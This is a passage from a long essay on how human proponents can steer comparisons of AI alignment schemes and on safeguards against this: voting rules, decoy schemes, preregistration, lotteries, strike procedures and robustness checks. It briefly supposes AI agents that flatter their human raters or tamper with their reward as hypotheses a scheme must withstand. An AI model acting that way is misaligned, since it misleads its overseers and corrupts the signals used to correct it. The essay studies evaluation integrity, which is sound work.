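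Having only five diagrams also means that many majorities are the same size, since they can only be 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0 if no diagram ranks two schemes equally. In the example with R, ranked pairs first accepts P's 4–1 victory over R, but the other two results are both 3–2. If it takes Q's victory over P next, Q wins. If it takes R's victory over Q next, P wins. Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton point out that ranked pairs is not fully defined without a rule for breaking such ties. In this example, Schulze's rule leaves P and Q tied.

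Independence of clones also leaves open which clone wins. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, illustrate this with 12 voters and four candidates, two of whom, a₁ and a₂, are clones:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a₁, a₂, b, c |
| 2 | a₂, a₁, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a₂, a₁ |
| 3 | c, a₂, a₁, b |

STV eliminates a₂ first because it has the fewest first-place votes, and a₁ then wins, even though nine of the 12 voters prefer a₂ to a₁. If the clones were two versions of an alignment scheme, the panel could adopt the version that most diagrams rank as less safe.

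Composition consistency is a stricter standard that rules this out. It requires the same result the panel would get by treating each group of clones as one candidate, picking the best group, and then applying the rule again within that group. Berker and colleagues found that most of the clone-independent rules they examined fail it, although one variant of ranked pairs meets it. They also give an efficient way to make any rule that treats candidates alike meet the standard.

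People may also fail to see that a rule is independent of clones. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that STV and ranked pairs meet a formal standard of obviousness, but Schulze's rule does not because it has no natural sequence of rounds to follow. A proponent who doubts that a rule has the property might withdraw a useful variant for fear of splitting the vote. Berker and colleagues suggest that such doubts may be one reason US parties still hold primaries before elections that use STV.

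### When pairwise majority has no cycles

None of this is needed if the diagrams produce a Condorcet winner. *Beyond Arrow* describes three conditions under which pairwise majority gives a complete ranking without cycles. The first two also require an odd number of diagrams.

- Single-peaked: the rankings fit along a single line, as in the earlier example of least to most human oversight.
- Group-separable: any set of schemes splits into two parts so that each diagram ranks one part entirely above the other, though the diagrams may disagree about which part is better.
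- Near-consensus: any two diagrams disagree about the order of at most one pair.

With single-peaked rankings, the winner is the middle scheme when the diagrams' first choices are lined up from left to right. The middle diagram and every diagram whose first choice lies further right rank it above any scheme to its left, and together they form a majority. The same argument works for schemes to its right. As *Reinstating Combinatorial Protections for Manipulation and Bribery* (2015) notes, the favourites of the median voters can therefore never lose a pairwise vote.

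Group-separable rankings could arise if some schemes rely on human raters and others don't. The rater-based schemes might all rank below the rest under a diagram in which the agent can flatter its raters, and all rank above them under a diagram with reliable raters. The schemes within each group would also have to split in the same way.

*Beyond Arrow* tests these conditions on MMLU data from HELM, with models as candidates and performance metrics, such as accuracy and speed, as voters. The tests cover 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, each on 57 subjects. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one condition held on every subject. Pairwise majority had no cycles in 93.7% of the individual profiles, compared with 66.6% for random rankings of the same size.

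Cycles appeared more often when the metrics had less in common. There were none with three measures of accuracy, but 19% of profiles had a cycle with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. On formal logic, for example, accuracy ranked the models GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 from best to worst. Speed ranked them Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and shortness of output ranked them GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5. On two of the three metrics, therefore, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4.

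Diagrams of different dangers probably resemble the mixed metrics more than the three measures of accuracy. A panel chooses them because they represent different hypotheses, and a scheme that does well under one may do badly under another. Larger sets of models also met the conditions less often, so a long list of schemes is more likely to fail them.

But pairwise majority often produces a winner even when the conditions fail. In a separate test on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning results, only four met any of the conditions. Pairwise majority still gave a complete ranking on 40 of the 80, and on another 21, one model beat all the others. A panel whose rankings fit none of the three patterns should therefore check the pairwise votes directly before rejecting the rule.

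Single-peaked rankings prevent cycles, but the same structure makes the best attack on a vote easier to find. *The Shield that Never Was* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2009) shows that with such rankings, plurality loses its resistance to adding and deleting candidates, and approval voting loses its resistance to adding and deleting voters. This matters little for a small comparison, since a computer could find the attack anyway.

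If no scheme beats all the others, *Beyond Arrow* recommends reporting the top cycle as a shortlist, along with the conflicting votes within it, and then choosing according to the application's priorities. On OpenML, this shortened the list on 18 of the 19 remaining datasets. In the example with R, all three schemes are in the top cycle, so the choice of priorities would decide the winner. Prioritising ease of training would favour P, while prioritising the prevention of reward tampering would favour Q. The panel therefore needs to include this fallback in the rule it fixes in advance.

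## Procedural safeguards before the comparison

To steer a comparison, a proponent needs a choice to make and some idea of how each option would affect P. A panel can limit steering by giving choices to people without a stake, or by making everyone choose before they can predict the result. The following procedure combines the two:

1. Fix the ranking criterion and the aggregation rule.
2. Publish the conditions that diagrams and schemes must meet.
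3. Let each side nominate an equal number of diagrams and strike some of the other's.
4. Merge near-duplicates by a stated test.
5. Select diagrams from the resulting pool by lot.
6. Have people without a stake draw the selected diagrams in full and read off the rankings, with the schemes' names hidden.
7. Publish what the panel excluded and why.

Until step 6, each diagram is only an outline that states a hypothesis and names its main variables. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, but clinical trials, psychology journals and arbitration offer evidence about several of the steps.

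### Fixing the criterion and the rule

The ranking criterion determines the order of the schemes under a given diagram. It might be whether an agent can gain reward by causing each harm on a list ordered by severity. The aggregation rule should include a tie-break and a fallback for majority cycles.

Fixing the voting rule before the comparison prevents anyone from choosing a rule to get the winner they want. This was possible in the earlier example with scheme R, where the Borda count elects P and the single transferable vote elects Q. An agreed order of severity also leaves less room for false reports, because a reader cannot decide alone which of two harms is worse.

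*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) proposes a "normative pre-analysis plan", a similar document for researchers who advise on policy. Among other things, the plan lists the adverse conditions a recommendation should withstand. A panel's list might include raters who are easy to flatter and attackers who can corrupt the training data. P's proponent could not then dismiss a failure under one of these conditions as outside the test's scope.

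The panel may later regret its choice of criterion, for example if the criterion rates every scheme equally under most of the diagrams. The panel should be able to change it, as long as it explains why and reports the results under both versions.

A proponent can get around this step mainly by working out the rankings privately before the panel meets, then presenting the rule that most helps their scheme as a matter of principle. A proponent who plans to submit decoys can also recommend the Borda count without knowing any rankings. A rule unaffected by clones would remove that advantage.

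### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Medical researchers once had more freedom to decide after a trial which result to emphasise. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Investigators in the later trials had to declare their main outcome in a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov.

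| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| Flow diagram accounting for participants | 5 (17%) | 14 (56%) |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the investigators had been free to present one of those as the main outcome, the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

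Other changes could also explain the drop. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes a new treatment's extra benefit harder to detect. The NHLBI had become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for the idea that later trials compared drugs with tougher alternatives, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Selective publication is unlikely, because nearly all trials of this size are published. Kaplan and Irvin stress that their small sample cannot show that registration caused the drop.

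Psychology has a stricter system, the registered report. Authors submit their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, and a journal that approves the plan promises to publish the results whatever they are. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

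Part of this gap may arise because registered reports more often contain replications. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Positive result rates in psychology* (Scheel, 2019), 42 of 68 registered reports contained replications, while none of the ordinary papers did. Among the registered reports, the success rate was 36% for replications and 54% for original studies. The original studies, of which there were only 26, still had a far lower success rate than the ordinary papers. The two groups of papers also came from different searches, and researchers who choose registered reports may differ from those who don't.

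A similar gap appeared in parapsychology, which studies claims such as telepathy. *Registered reports*, a 2019 study, found that 8.4% of 131 statistical tests in registered reports were significant, compared with 28.4% of 232 tests in other papers. Neither the topic nor the date explained the difference. About 5% of tests will be significant by chance at the usual threshold, so the registered reports give little sign of a real effect.

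Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers post a plan without a journal reviewing it first, has weaker support. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 people against 116), which should help them detect real effects, but adjusting for sample size did not reveal a difference in positive results.

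Two earlier studies found fewer positive results in preregistered work, but both included registered reports in that group. Scheel also counted only the first hypothesis in each paper, whereas van den Akker and colleagues tried to include all of them, and secondary hypotheses may fail more often.

The results suggest that a panel should have someone without a stake approve the plan, rather than rely on one that a proponent has only filed. The panel should also promise in advance to publish the verdict. Registered reports may have fewer positive results partly because their negative results get published too. Without such a promise, a funder could commission several comparisons and publish only the one it prefers.

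Committing early need not make research dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated registered reports higher for rigour than comparable ordinary papers and saw no difference in novelty or creativity.

An adversarial collaboration goes further by having researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what would count against each side. Supporters of P and Q would write the criterion together. Each side could guard against tricks it knows the other might use, but either could delay the comparison by refusing to agree. None of the studies above measured how well such collaborations work, so the case for them here rests on reasoning rather than on a comparable drop in positive results.

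### A fixed menu of methods

Fixing every detail in advance can waste the investigator's expertise. In *Optimal Estimation When Researcher and Social Preferences Are Misaligned*, Spiess (2025) analyses a compromise in which a designer, such as a drug regulator or a journal, fixes the set of permitted methods and an investigator chooses from it before seeing the data. The investigator knows more about the experiment, but may want a large effect rather than an accurate estimate.

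Early commitment is not enough here, because an investigator can commit to a biased method. Spiess's solution is for the designer to fix the bias, for example by permitting only unbiased methods, whose estimates are right on average. Write τ for the true effect, τ̂ for the estimate and τ̃ for the result the investigator wants. If the investigator tries to minimise the expected squared distance between τ̂ and τ̃, then for unbiased methods

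$$E[(\hat\tau-\tilde\tau)^2] = E[(\hat\tau-\tau)^2] + E[(\tau-\tilde\tau)^2].$$

The choice of method does not affect the last term. The investigator can therefore do no better than choose the most accurate method on the menu, which is what the designer wants.

An example in the 2018 version of Spiess's paper shows why the menu should not be too short. A worker would earn $1,190 with job training and $1,080 without it, so the true effect is $110. A coin toss decides whether the worker gets the training, and the analyst sees only one of the two earnings. A simple unbiased method gives an estimate of $2,380 if the worker gets the training and −$2,160 if not. These average $110, but the standard error is $2,270. An investigator who can predict that such a worker earns about $1,100 can subtract that figure from the earnings first. The two possible estimates are then $180 and $40, which still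 average $110, and the standard error falls to $70.

A panel could use the same division of labour. It might permit several aggregation rules that treat all schemes alike and ignore clones, then let an expert choose one. But the mathematical guarantee doesn't carry over, because proving that a method is unbiased relies on a randomised experiment, and no experiment supplies a correct ranking of alignment schemes. Each permitted rule may still help P under some profiles, so the expert has to choose before anyone derives the rankings.

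### Conditions for entry

Publishing the conditions for including a diagram makes it harder to add a convenient one or drop an awkward one. The conditions can also limit how a diagram represents a hypothesis. For models fitted to data, Eliaz and colleagues suggest capping complexity and adding further tests of fit.

For diagrams, a panel could require that:

- the hypothesis does not contradict known facts about the system;
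- every harm named in the criterion has its own node;
- the nominator gives a reason for each missing arrow that would complete a path to a harm;
- any estimated effect comes with a list of the variables the nominator tried and the common causes they ruled out.

The second condition would stop P's proponent from hiding the reward function inside the state node. The last condition would relieve a critic of some of the work, since the critic otherwise has to name every common cause.

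The panel could admit one version of each scheme, chosen by that scheme's supporters, with a full description of its training and human oversight. This would block most decoys and stop P's proponent from entering a weak version of Q. Supporters should also declare how many versions they tried.

Such conditions take work to meet, which may discourage small research groups or exclude a promising idea that nobody has developed yet. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) concludes that even when a journal could deter all manipulation, for example by requiring preregistered experiments, doing so is not the best policy if the experiments are too burdensome for researchers. A panel may similarly do better with a modest standard that most groups can meet.

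P's proponent can still try to influence the conditions. For example, a reasonable-sounding demand for published experimental evidence would exclude most hypotheses about systems that nobody has built. This would protect P if its worst failures involve such systems. The panel should therefore write the conditions before it receives nominations, and let people without a stake apply them.

### Nominations and strikes

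Suppose each side nominates six diagrams and strikes two of the other's, leaving four from each. Both sides have a reason to look for hypotheses that a neutral group might miss, and neither can fill the pool with its own diagrams. The strikes also let each side easily remove the other's least credible nominations.

But if each side nominates only diagrams that favour its own scheme, the result is 4 against 4 whatever the evidence suggests, so the panel also needs diagrams from people without a stake. Suppose that, after the panel merges duplicates, these people have contributed 12 diagrams, 4 favouring P and 8 favouring Q. The full pool then has 20 diagrams, 8 for P and 12 for Q.

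Letting each side nominate the same number of diagrams helps whichever scheme is behind. If the panel selected five of the 12 neutral diagrams at random, P would win with probability 0.152. Adding both sides' nominations to the pool raises that probability to 0.296. A panel that trusts its neutral contributors can reduce this effect by allowing each side fewer nominations.

Giving both sides the same number of strikes is fair only if both know which items to strike. In arbitration between US investors and brokerage firms, the parties receive a random list of arbitrators and can each strike a limited number. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied about 5,000 disputes from 1998 to 2019. Arbitrators who tended to favour the industry were 50% more likely to be chosen than those who favoured consumers. If both parties had been equally well informed, industry-friendly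 arbitrators should have had no such advantage.

The main reason was that firms were better at striking consumer-friendly arbitrators. Their advantage grew with experience and shrank when the consumer hired a lawyer who specialised in arbitration. An accounting firm had verified that the lists were random, so the problem arose after they were generated. In Egan and colleagues' model, allowing more strikes would reduce consumers' awards further.

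A laboratory that has spent years developing P may likewise know best which diagrams would hurt it. The panel can limit this advantage by allowing few strikes and giving the less experienced side expert help. It should also restrict strikes to the other side's nominations, because equal strikes from a common pool help whichever scheme is already ahead. If each side could strike three diagrams from the whole pool of 20, five for P and nine for Q would remain, and P's chance in a draw of five would fall from 0.296 to 0.203.

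### Merging near-duplicates

Before the draw, the panel should apply the test suggested earlier and merge any diagrams that a single discovery would refute together. This stops a proponent from entering one hypothesis several times. If three of P's eight diagrams were versions of one hypothesis, merging them would leave P with six diagrams and Q with 12, and P's chance in a draw of five would fall to 0.176.

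The test requires judgment, and merging can discard a real difference between two hypotheses. P's proponent may also try to evade the test by adding a different minor assumption to each version, so that no single discovery refutes them all. The people who apply the test should therefore look only at the central hypothesis in each outline. They should finish before anyone derives the rankings, or they could merge whichever diagrams favour Q.

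### Selecting diagrams by lot

A lottery removes the choice of which admitted diagrams to use. Suppose the panel can analyse only five of the 20. If P's proponent were allowed to pick them, they would choose at least three of the eight that favour P and always win.

If the panel picks at random, there are 15,504 possible sets of five. P wins if the set contains three, four or five of its eight diagrams:

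$$\Pr(P\text{ wins}) = \frac{\binom{8}{3}\binom{12}{2}+\binom{8}{4}\binom{12}{1}+\binom{8}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}} = \frac{3696+840+56}{15504} \approx 0.296.$$

With eleven diagrams, P needs at least six:

$$\Pr(P\text{ wins}) = \frac{\binom{8}{6}\binom{12}{5}+\binom{8}{7}\binom{12}{4}+\binom{8}{8}\binom{12}{3}}{\binom{20}{11}} = \frac{22176+3960+220}{167960} \approx 0.157.$$

The same method gives the other figures in this table:

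| Diagrams selected | P's chance if selected by lot | Result if P's proponent picks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.296 | P wins |
| 11 | 0.157 | P wins |
| 15 | 0.051 | P wins |
| 17 | 0 | Q wins |

A larger draw helps the scheme with more support in the pool. It does much less to restrain a proponent who can choose what goes into the set, since P could still win eight to seven in a set of 15.

With the lottery, chance may decide the verdict. A 30% risk that the pool's minority wins is high for an important decision, so a panel that can analyse all 20 diagrams should do so. The lottery is useful when analysing them all would take too long.

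A proponent of P can also add diagrams that favour it to the pool. Adding two raises P's chance of winning a draw of five from 0.296 to 0.406, and adding four raises it to 0.5. A proponent could repeat the draw in private and announce only the best result. With three draws from the original pool, P would win at least once with probability 0.65. The panel can prevent repeated draws by numbering the diagrams publicly and naming a future source of random numbers, such as a state lottery draw on a given date.

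### Drawing and reading without a stake

After the lottery selects the outlines, the panel can split the work of turning them into full diagrams between two groups, to make it harder to favour a scheme. The first group draws the hypotheses about the world without knowing which schemes are being compared. The second adds the schemes, using written descriptions labelled only with code letters, and reads off the rankings.

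Drawing a diagram without knowing the schemes resembles another part of Spiess's work. An investigator who has not fixed every method in advance can give a colleague part of the data and ask for a prediction about the rest. The colleague can explore freely because they cannot adjust the prediction to fit outcomes they have not seen. People who draw the diagram can explore in a similar way, but the safeguard is weaker because they may guess which schemes are likely to appear.

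Blinding works less well for the people who insert the schemes, since experts may recognise the schemes anyway. The panel can choose experts from neighbouring fields, but those experts may make more mistakes. Blinding also does not resolve honest disagreement between modellers.

P's proponent may try to influence who is chosen as modeller. According to Egan and colleagues' model of arbitration, choosing arbitrators without the parties' input would raise consumers' average awards by $60,000. About 60% of the increase comes from removing firms' advantage in striking candidates from the list. The other 40% comes from changing the behaviour of arbitrators, who lean towards the better-informed party because they are paid only if selected. Egan and colleagues suggest that a flat wage might reduce this incentive. A panel could pay modellers the same amount whether or not it selects them again, and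 keep both sides out of the selection.

If the two sides insist on a say, how they choose matters. In *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight tested two methods with 158 students, who were paired to choose one of five options. In the usual method, each person vetoed two options and ranked the other three, and the option with the best combined rank won. Only 26% to 50% of people vetoed and ranked truthfully, depending on their assigned preferences. Someone who expects the other side to veto a bad option can use their own veto on a strong one, and the bad option may survive if both sides do this.

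In the alternative, shortlisting, one person named three options and the other chose among them. When the two had exactly opposite preferences, the case closest to a contest between P and Q, the compromise option failed to win in 27% of cases under the usual method and 18% under shortlisting. Shortlisting also did better with the other three sets of preferences, although one of those differences was not significant. De Clippel and colleagues assumed that both sides know each other's preferences. Shortlisting may not be fair either when one side knows much less about the candidates, as investors often do.

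### Publishing the exclusions

The panel should publish every nominated diagram and scheme and, for each one that dropped out, the step and the reason. In the example, it could report that the two sides nominated 12 diagrams and struck four, that neutral contributors supplied the rest of the pool of 20, and that the lottery then selected five. Medical journals use flow diagrams to account for trial participants in a similar way.

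A published record of hypotheses makes it harder to quietly drop an inconvenient one. Selective reporting can badly distort evidence. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones. *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) models a related problem, in which a drug company chooses which statistics to report to the regulator judging its drug. Without a plan made in advance, the regulator has no list it can use to check whether any are missing.

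Publishing the record takes little effort, but it gives readers more to examine, and a proponent can bury one important exclusion among dozens of trivial ones. The record also omits any hypothesis that nobody nominated and any version of P that its developers tested privately and never declared. It is most useful to someone who later reruns the comparison with the excluded diagrams restored.

### Who chooses the safeguards?

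Someone still has to choose the pool, the conditions for entry and the aggregation rule. If P's proponent can influence those choices, the safeguards may only shift the steering of the comparison to an earlier stage. Someone would also have to write any further procedure for choosing the safeguards. *Individual Choice of a Political-Economic Process* (1972) observes that choosing a rule for choosing rules resembles an infinite regress.

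A sceptic could therefore argue that the whole procedure is futile. Gans showed that an institution can steer a decision using only authorised procedures, so each new procedure may give the proponent another way to steer the result. An elaborate process could even make matters worse by lending authority to a verdict that the proponent arranged at the start.

One response is to look for a rule that Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call self-stable, meaning that no other rule would beat it in a vote held under its own terms. They studied rules that differ in how large a majority they require to replace the status quo. Suppose three members of a five-person panel want to require four votes for any change. Simple majority is then not self-stable, because those three members could vote to replace it. The four-vote rule is self-stable if no alternative to it has four supporters.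 Barbera and Jackson show that a self-stable rule does not always exist. Even when one does, it may be a poor rule for comparing schemes.

In *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, Dietrich suggests a way for a group to decide without agreeing on a rule. Each person names the procedure they consider right, and the group adopts the option that the largest number of those procedures would select. In the example with scheme R, if three panel members named the Borda count and two named the single transferable vote, P would win by three to two. The method respects people's views about procedure, but it is itself a rule that someone has to choose. A member who already knows the rankings can also name the Borda count just because it elects P.

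The panel could instead require both sides to agree on the first rule. That ends the regress, but it also lets either side veto the comparison.

A better reply to the sceptic is that a choice is worth less to a proponent who cannot foresee its effect. Suppose P's proponent may pick five diagrams before anyone has derived the rankings, and each pick has a probability s of favouring P. If the picks are independent, P wins with probability

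$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}s^k(1-s)^{5-k}.$$

| Chance that each pick favours P | Chance that P wins |
|---|---|
| 0.4 (no better than the pool) | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 1 (rankings known) | 1 |

(The first figure is slightly above the lottery's 0.296 because the formula ignores the limited size of the pool.)

A proponent who cannot predict the results gains no advantage from choosing the diagrams, but one with moderate foresight regains much of it. Proponents can often guess from a diagram's outline how the schemes will rank under it. If P relies on human ratings, for example, its proponent will expect it to do badly under any hypothesis in which the agent can flatter raters. Asking the proponent to choose early is therefore a weak protection, and the panel should instead choose by lottery or leave the choice to people without a stake.

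The effect of an aggregation rule is harder to predict, because it depends on the whole profile and on which schemes enter. Committing early should therefore work better for aggregation rules, especially if a funder adopts one rule for a long series of comparisons. P's proponent may guess which rule would help P in the first comparison, but not in later ones with different rivals and hypotheses. The sceptic is right that somebody has to make the first choice, but that person need not know which scheme it will help.

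## Checking a finished comparison

Suppose a funder wants to know how far to trust a finished comparison it took no part in, where P beat Q and the decoy D under the Borda count. Five tests show how much that result depends on particular schemes, diagrams and rules. The tests require only the profile of rankings, so a reviewer who has received just the winner's name will need to ask for the rankings first.

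### The full pairwise table

Start by counting how many diagrams rank each scheme above each of the others.

| | Above P | Above Q | Above D | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Q | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Q beats each rival by three diagrams to two, but P wins the Borda count. Each scheme's Borda total is the sum of its row, so the table also shows that P's lead comes from its score against D.

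This mismatch gives the reviewer a reason to ask who chose the Borda count and whether they had already seen the rankings, even though it is not an arithmetic error and the rule could be defended on principle. If no scheme beats all the others, the reviewer should also ask in what order the panel compared them.

### Removing schemes

The next check is to remove each scheme in turn and recompute the result. Without D, Q beats P by three points to two. Without Q, P beats D in all five diagrams, and without P, Q beats D by three to two. The first result is the warning sign, because removing a losing scheme changed the winner.

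Removing one scheme at a time can miss a larger set of decoys. If P's proponent had entered two decoys just below P, P would lead Q by three points. Removing either decoy would still leave P ahead by one, and Q would win only if both were removed. The reviewer should also try removing groups of schemes, which is quick on a computer because ten schemes give only 1,013 possible lists of two or more.

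This test can't reveal a good scheme that nobody entered, or show that the panel compared P with a weak version of Q. For that, the reviewer has to read the description of each scheme and ask the rival's supporters whether they recognise it.

### Removing and adding diagrams

The third test is to find the smallest number of diagrams that must be removed or added to change the winner. With D gone, Q leads P by one diagram, so it takes two removals or two additions to make P win. If Q led by m diagrams, it would take m + 1 removals or additions.

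The original verdict for P is even weaker, because with D on the list and the Borda count as the rule, removing d1 alone puts Q ahead by six points to five.

A reviewer can also count how many rankings someone would have to alter to change the result, as Gordienko and colleagues did for benchmarks. If the list contains only P and Q, altering one ranking is enough.

Oh suggests thresholds for checks of this kind on AI leaderboards. A comparison counts as fragile if the leader wins on 60% of the tasks or fewer, or if removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer would erase its lead. Oh also checks the size of the lead, which requires scores. More than half of the comparisons between top models on ten leaderboards failed at least one of these three checks. Q's victory would be fragile by the first two thresholds if they were applied to votes, because Q wins under exactly three of the five diagrams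 (60%) and would lose its lead if one of those three were removed. With two schemes and five diagrams, the winner would need at least four diagrams to pass.

### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, ran a similar test on Chatbot Arena and other leaderboards. These leaderboards fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a score θ_i so that

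$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

The researchers wanted to find a very small set of votes whose removal would change the ranking. Trying every set was impractical. The human votes they used from Chatbot Arena numbered 57,477, which gives about 1.65 billion pairs of votes alone, and each pair would require fitting the scores again. They used a shortcut instead:

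1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. For each vote, estimate how much removing it would change the gap between two closely ranked models.
3. Remove the votes with the largest estimated effects against the model that is behind.
4. Fit the scores again without those votes, and check whether the order has changed.

Because the last step is exact, every reported reversal is real. But the search can miss reversals, so a leaderboard that passes may still be fragile. Checking about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

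| Data | Results removed | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. It had lost both votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. MT-bench was far more robust to such removals. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, while the Arena relies on whatever questions and votes its visitors submit.

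The comparison of schemes is no safer than the Arena ranking, even though two diagrams out of five is a much larger share than two votes out of 57,477. The Arena result is a worst case, and removing two votes at random would hardly ever matter, whereas removing two of the five diagrams at random would make P win three times in ten.

### Every subset of diagrams

The fourth test recomputes the verdict for every possible set of diagrams. Five diagrams have 31 non-empty subsets. With P and Q as the only schemes, the results are:

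| Diagrams in the set | P wins | Q wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 16 | 9 |

Q wins 16 of the 31 comparisons, P wins six, and nine are ties. A proponent of P who could quietly drop two diagrams would have three ways to make it win.

The reviewer should remove any decoys before running this test. If D stays on the list and the Borda count is the rule, P wins 16 subsets, Q wins nine, and six are ties. A proponent of P could cite those figures as evidence that its win is robust.

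### Multiverse analysis

Statisticians have a similar method for data analysis. Researchers have to decide, for example, which data points to exclude and where to split a variable into categories. Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, pointed out that they often present one set of choices as if no other had been possible, even when the choices were arbitrary. A multiverse analysis repeats the calculation for every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. A specification curve, a closely related method, arranges the estimates by size and shows which choices produced each one. (A specification is one complete combination of choices.)

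A reviewer could build a small multiverse for the running example from three rules (plurality, the Borda count and pairwise majority) and two lists of schemes, one with D and one without. Q wins in five of the six combinations. P wins only when the reviewer uses the Borda count and includes D, so the reviewer knows to question those two choices.

Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, did this for four topics. One was why some welfare states are more generous than others, which they studied with data from 33 countries between 1960 and 2016. They ran 396,360,216 regressions, combining every set that can be drawn from 18 explanatory variables with different samples, measures of generosity and statistical methods. Most of the variables had a statistically significant effect in only 20% to 40% of the estimates. Almost all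 had many estimates in each direction, so a researcher could have found support for either conclusion. A much smaller random sample of the regressions gave nearly the same results. A panel with 30 diagrams could likewise test a sample of their more than one billion subsets.

### Bad specifications and good ones

The main criticism of such counts is that they treat bad specifications as equal to good ones. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) illustrated this with simulated data in which inflammation raises depression, with a true effect of 0.20. They mechanically combined 19 ways to measure inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers. The median effect across the 1,216 specifications was 0.01, which would suggest that inflammation has no effect.

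Many of the specifications were wrong for the question. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, so controlling for fatigue distorts the relationship between them. Del Giudice and Gangestad judged that about 99% of the specifications did not belong in the analysis.

The sociologist Katrin Auspurg raised the same objection to Ganslmeier and Vlandas's study. She argued that including unjustified models can greatly overstate uncertainty and hide robust findings, according to a summary of her letter in Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025). When she reanalysed one of their applications, only 1,152 of 92,160 specifications met her rules.

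Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) argued in *Reply to Auspurg* that researchers often disagree about which specifications are justified, so restricting the set too early may assume away the uncertainty that the analysis should measure. They also noted that more than 65% of the estimates in Auspurg's own restricted set were statistically insignificant.

Choosing which specifications to keep gives a researcher another chance to cherry-pick. Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that researchers must defend each exclusion with evidence or theory, so readers can check the reasons. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, are less confident, because researchers could still look at the results before deciding what to exclude. They describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same data about teenagers and digital technology. One concluded that any link between technology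 use and well-being was small. The other, which looked at girls' use of social media, found a substantial negative link.

Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, offers a way to make part of this dispute explicit. Whether to control for a variable depends on what causes what, so Okubo draws a causal graph for each rival view and runs a separate multiverse within each graph, using only the specifications that it permits. One application asks whether union membership raises wages. Researchers disagree about whether a worker's occupation affects union membership or results from it. When Okubo pooled all the specifications, a fifth of the estimates were negative and the finding failed a standard test of robustness. Yet each of the six graphs that allowed an estimate gave a positive and significant effect. (A seventh allowed none with the available data.)

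Pooling can also hide a real disagreement. In Okubo's simulations, a finding could pass the standard tests even though the graphs implied effects that differed by a factor of five.

A panel can likewise exclude diagrams that contradict known facts and then report which of the remaining diagrams favour each scheme. The figure of 16 subsets out of 31 is not the probability that Q is safer. Rohrer and colleagues warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most frequent result is the most likely to be true. The subsets all reuse the same five diagrams, so the count adds no evidence to the original split of three to two. It is useful for showing which omissions would change the winner. *IPMAN* (2026) notes that scholars generally prefer to use a multiverse to learn about the specifications, but argues that current ways of presenting the results make this difficult.

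### Near-identical rankings

The last test is to look for schemes or diagrams that might be copies. D ranks directly below P in all five diagrams. If each diagram ranked three schemes at random, the chance of this would be one in 243. But real rankings are not random, and two good schemes may rank side by side on their merits, so the reviewer should compare the descriptions of P and D before calling D a decoy.

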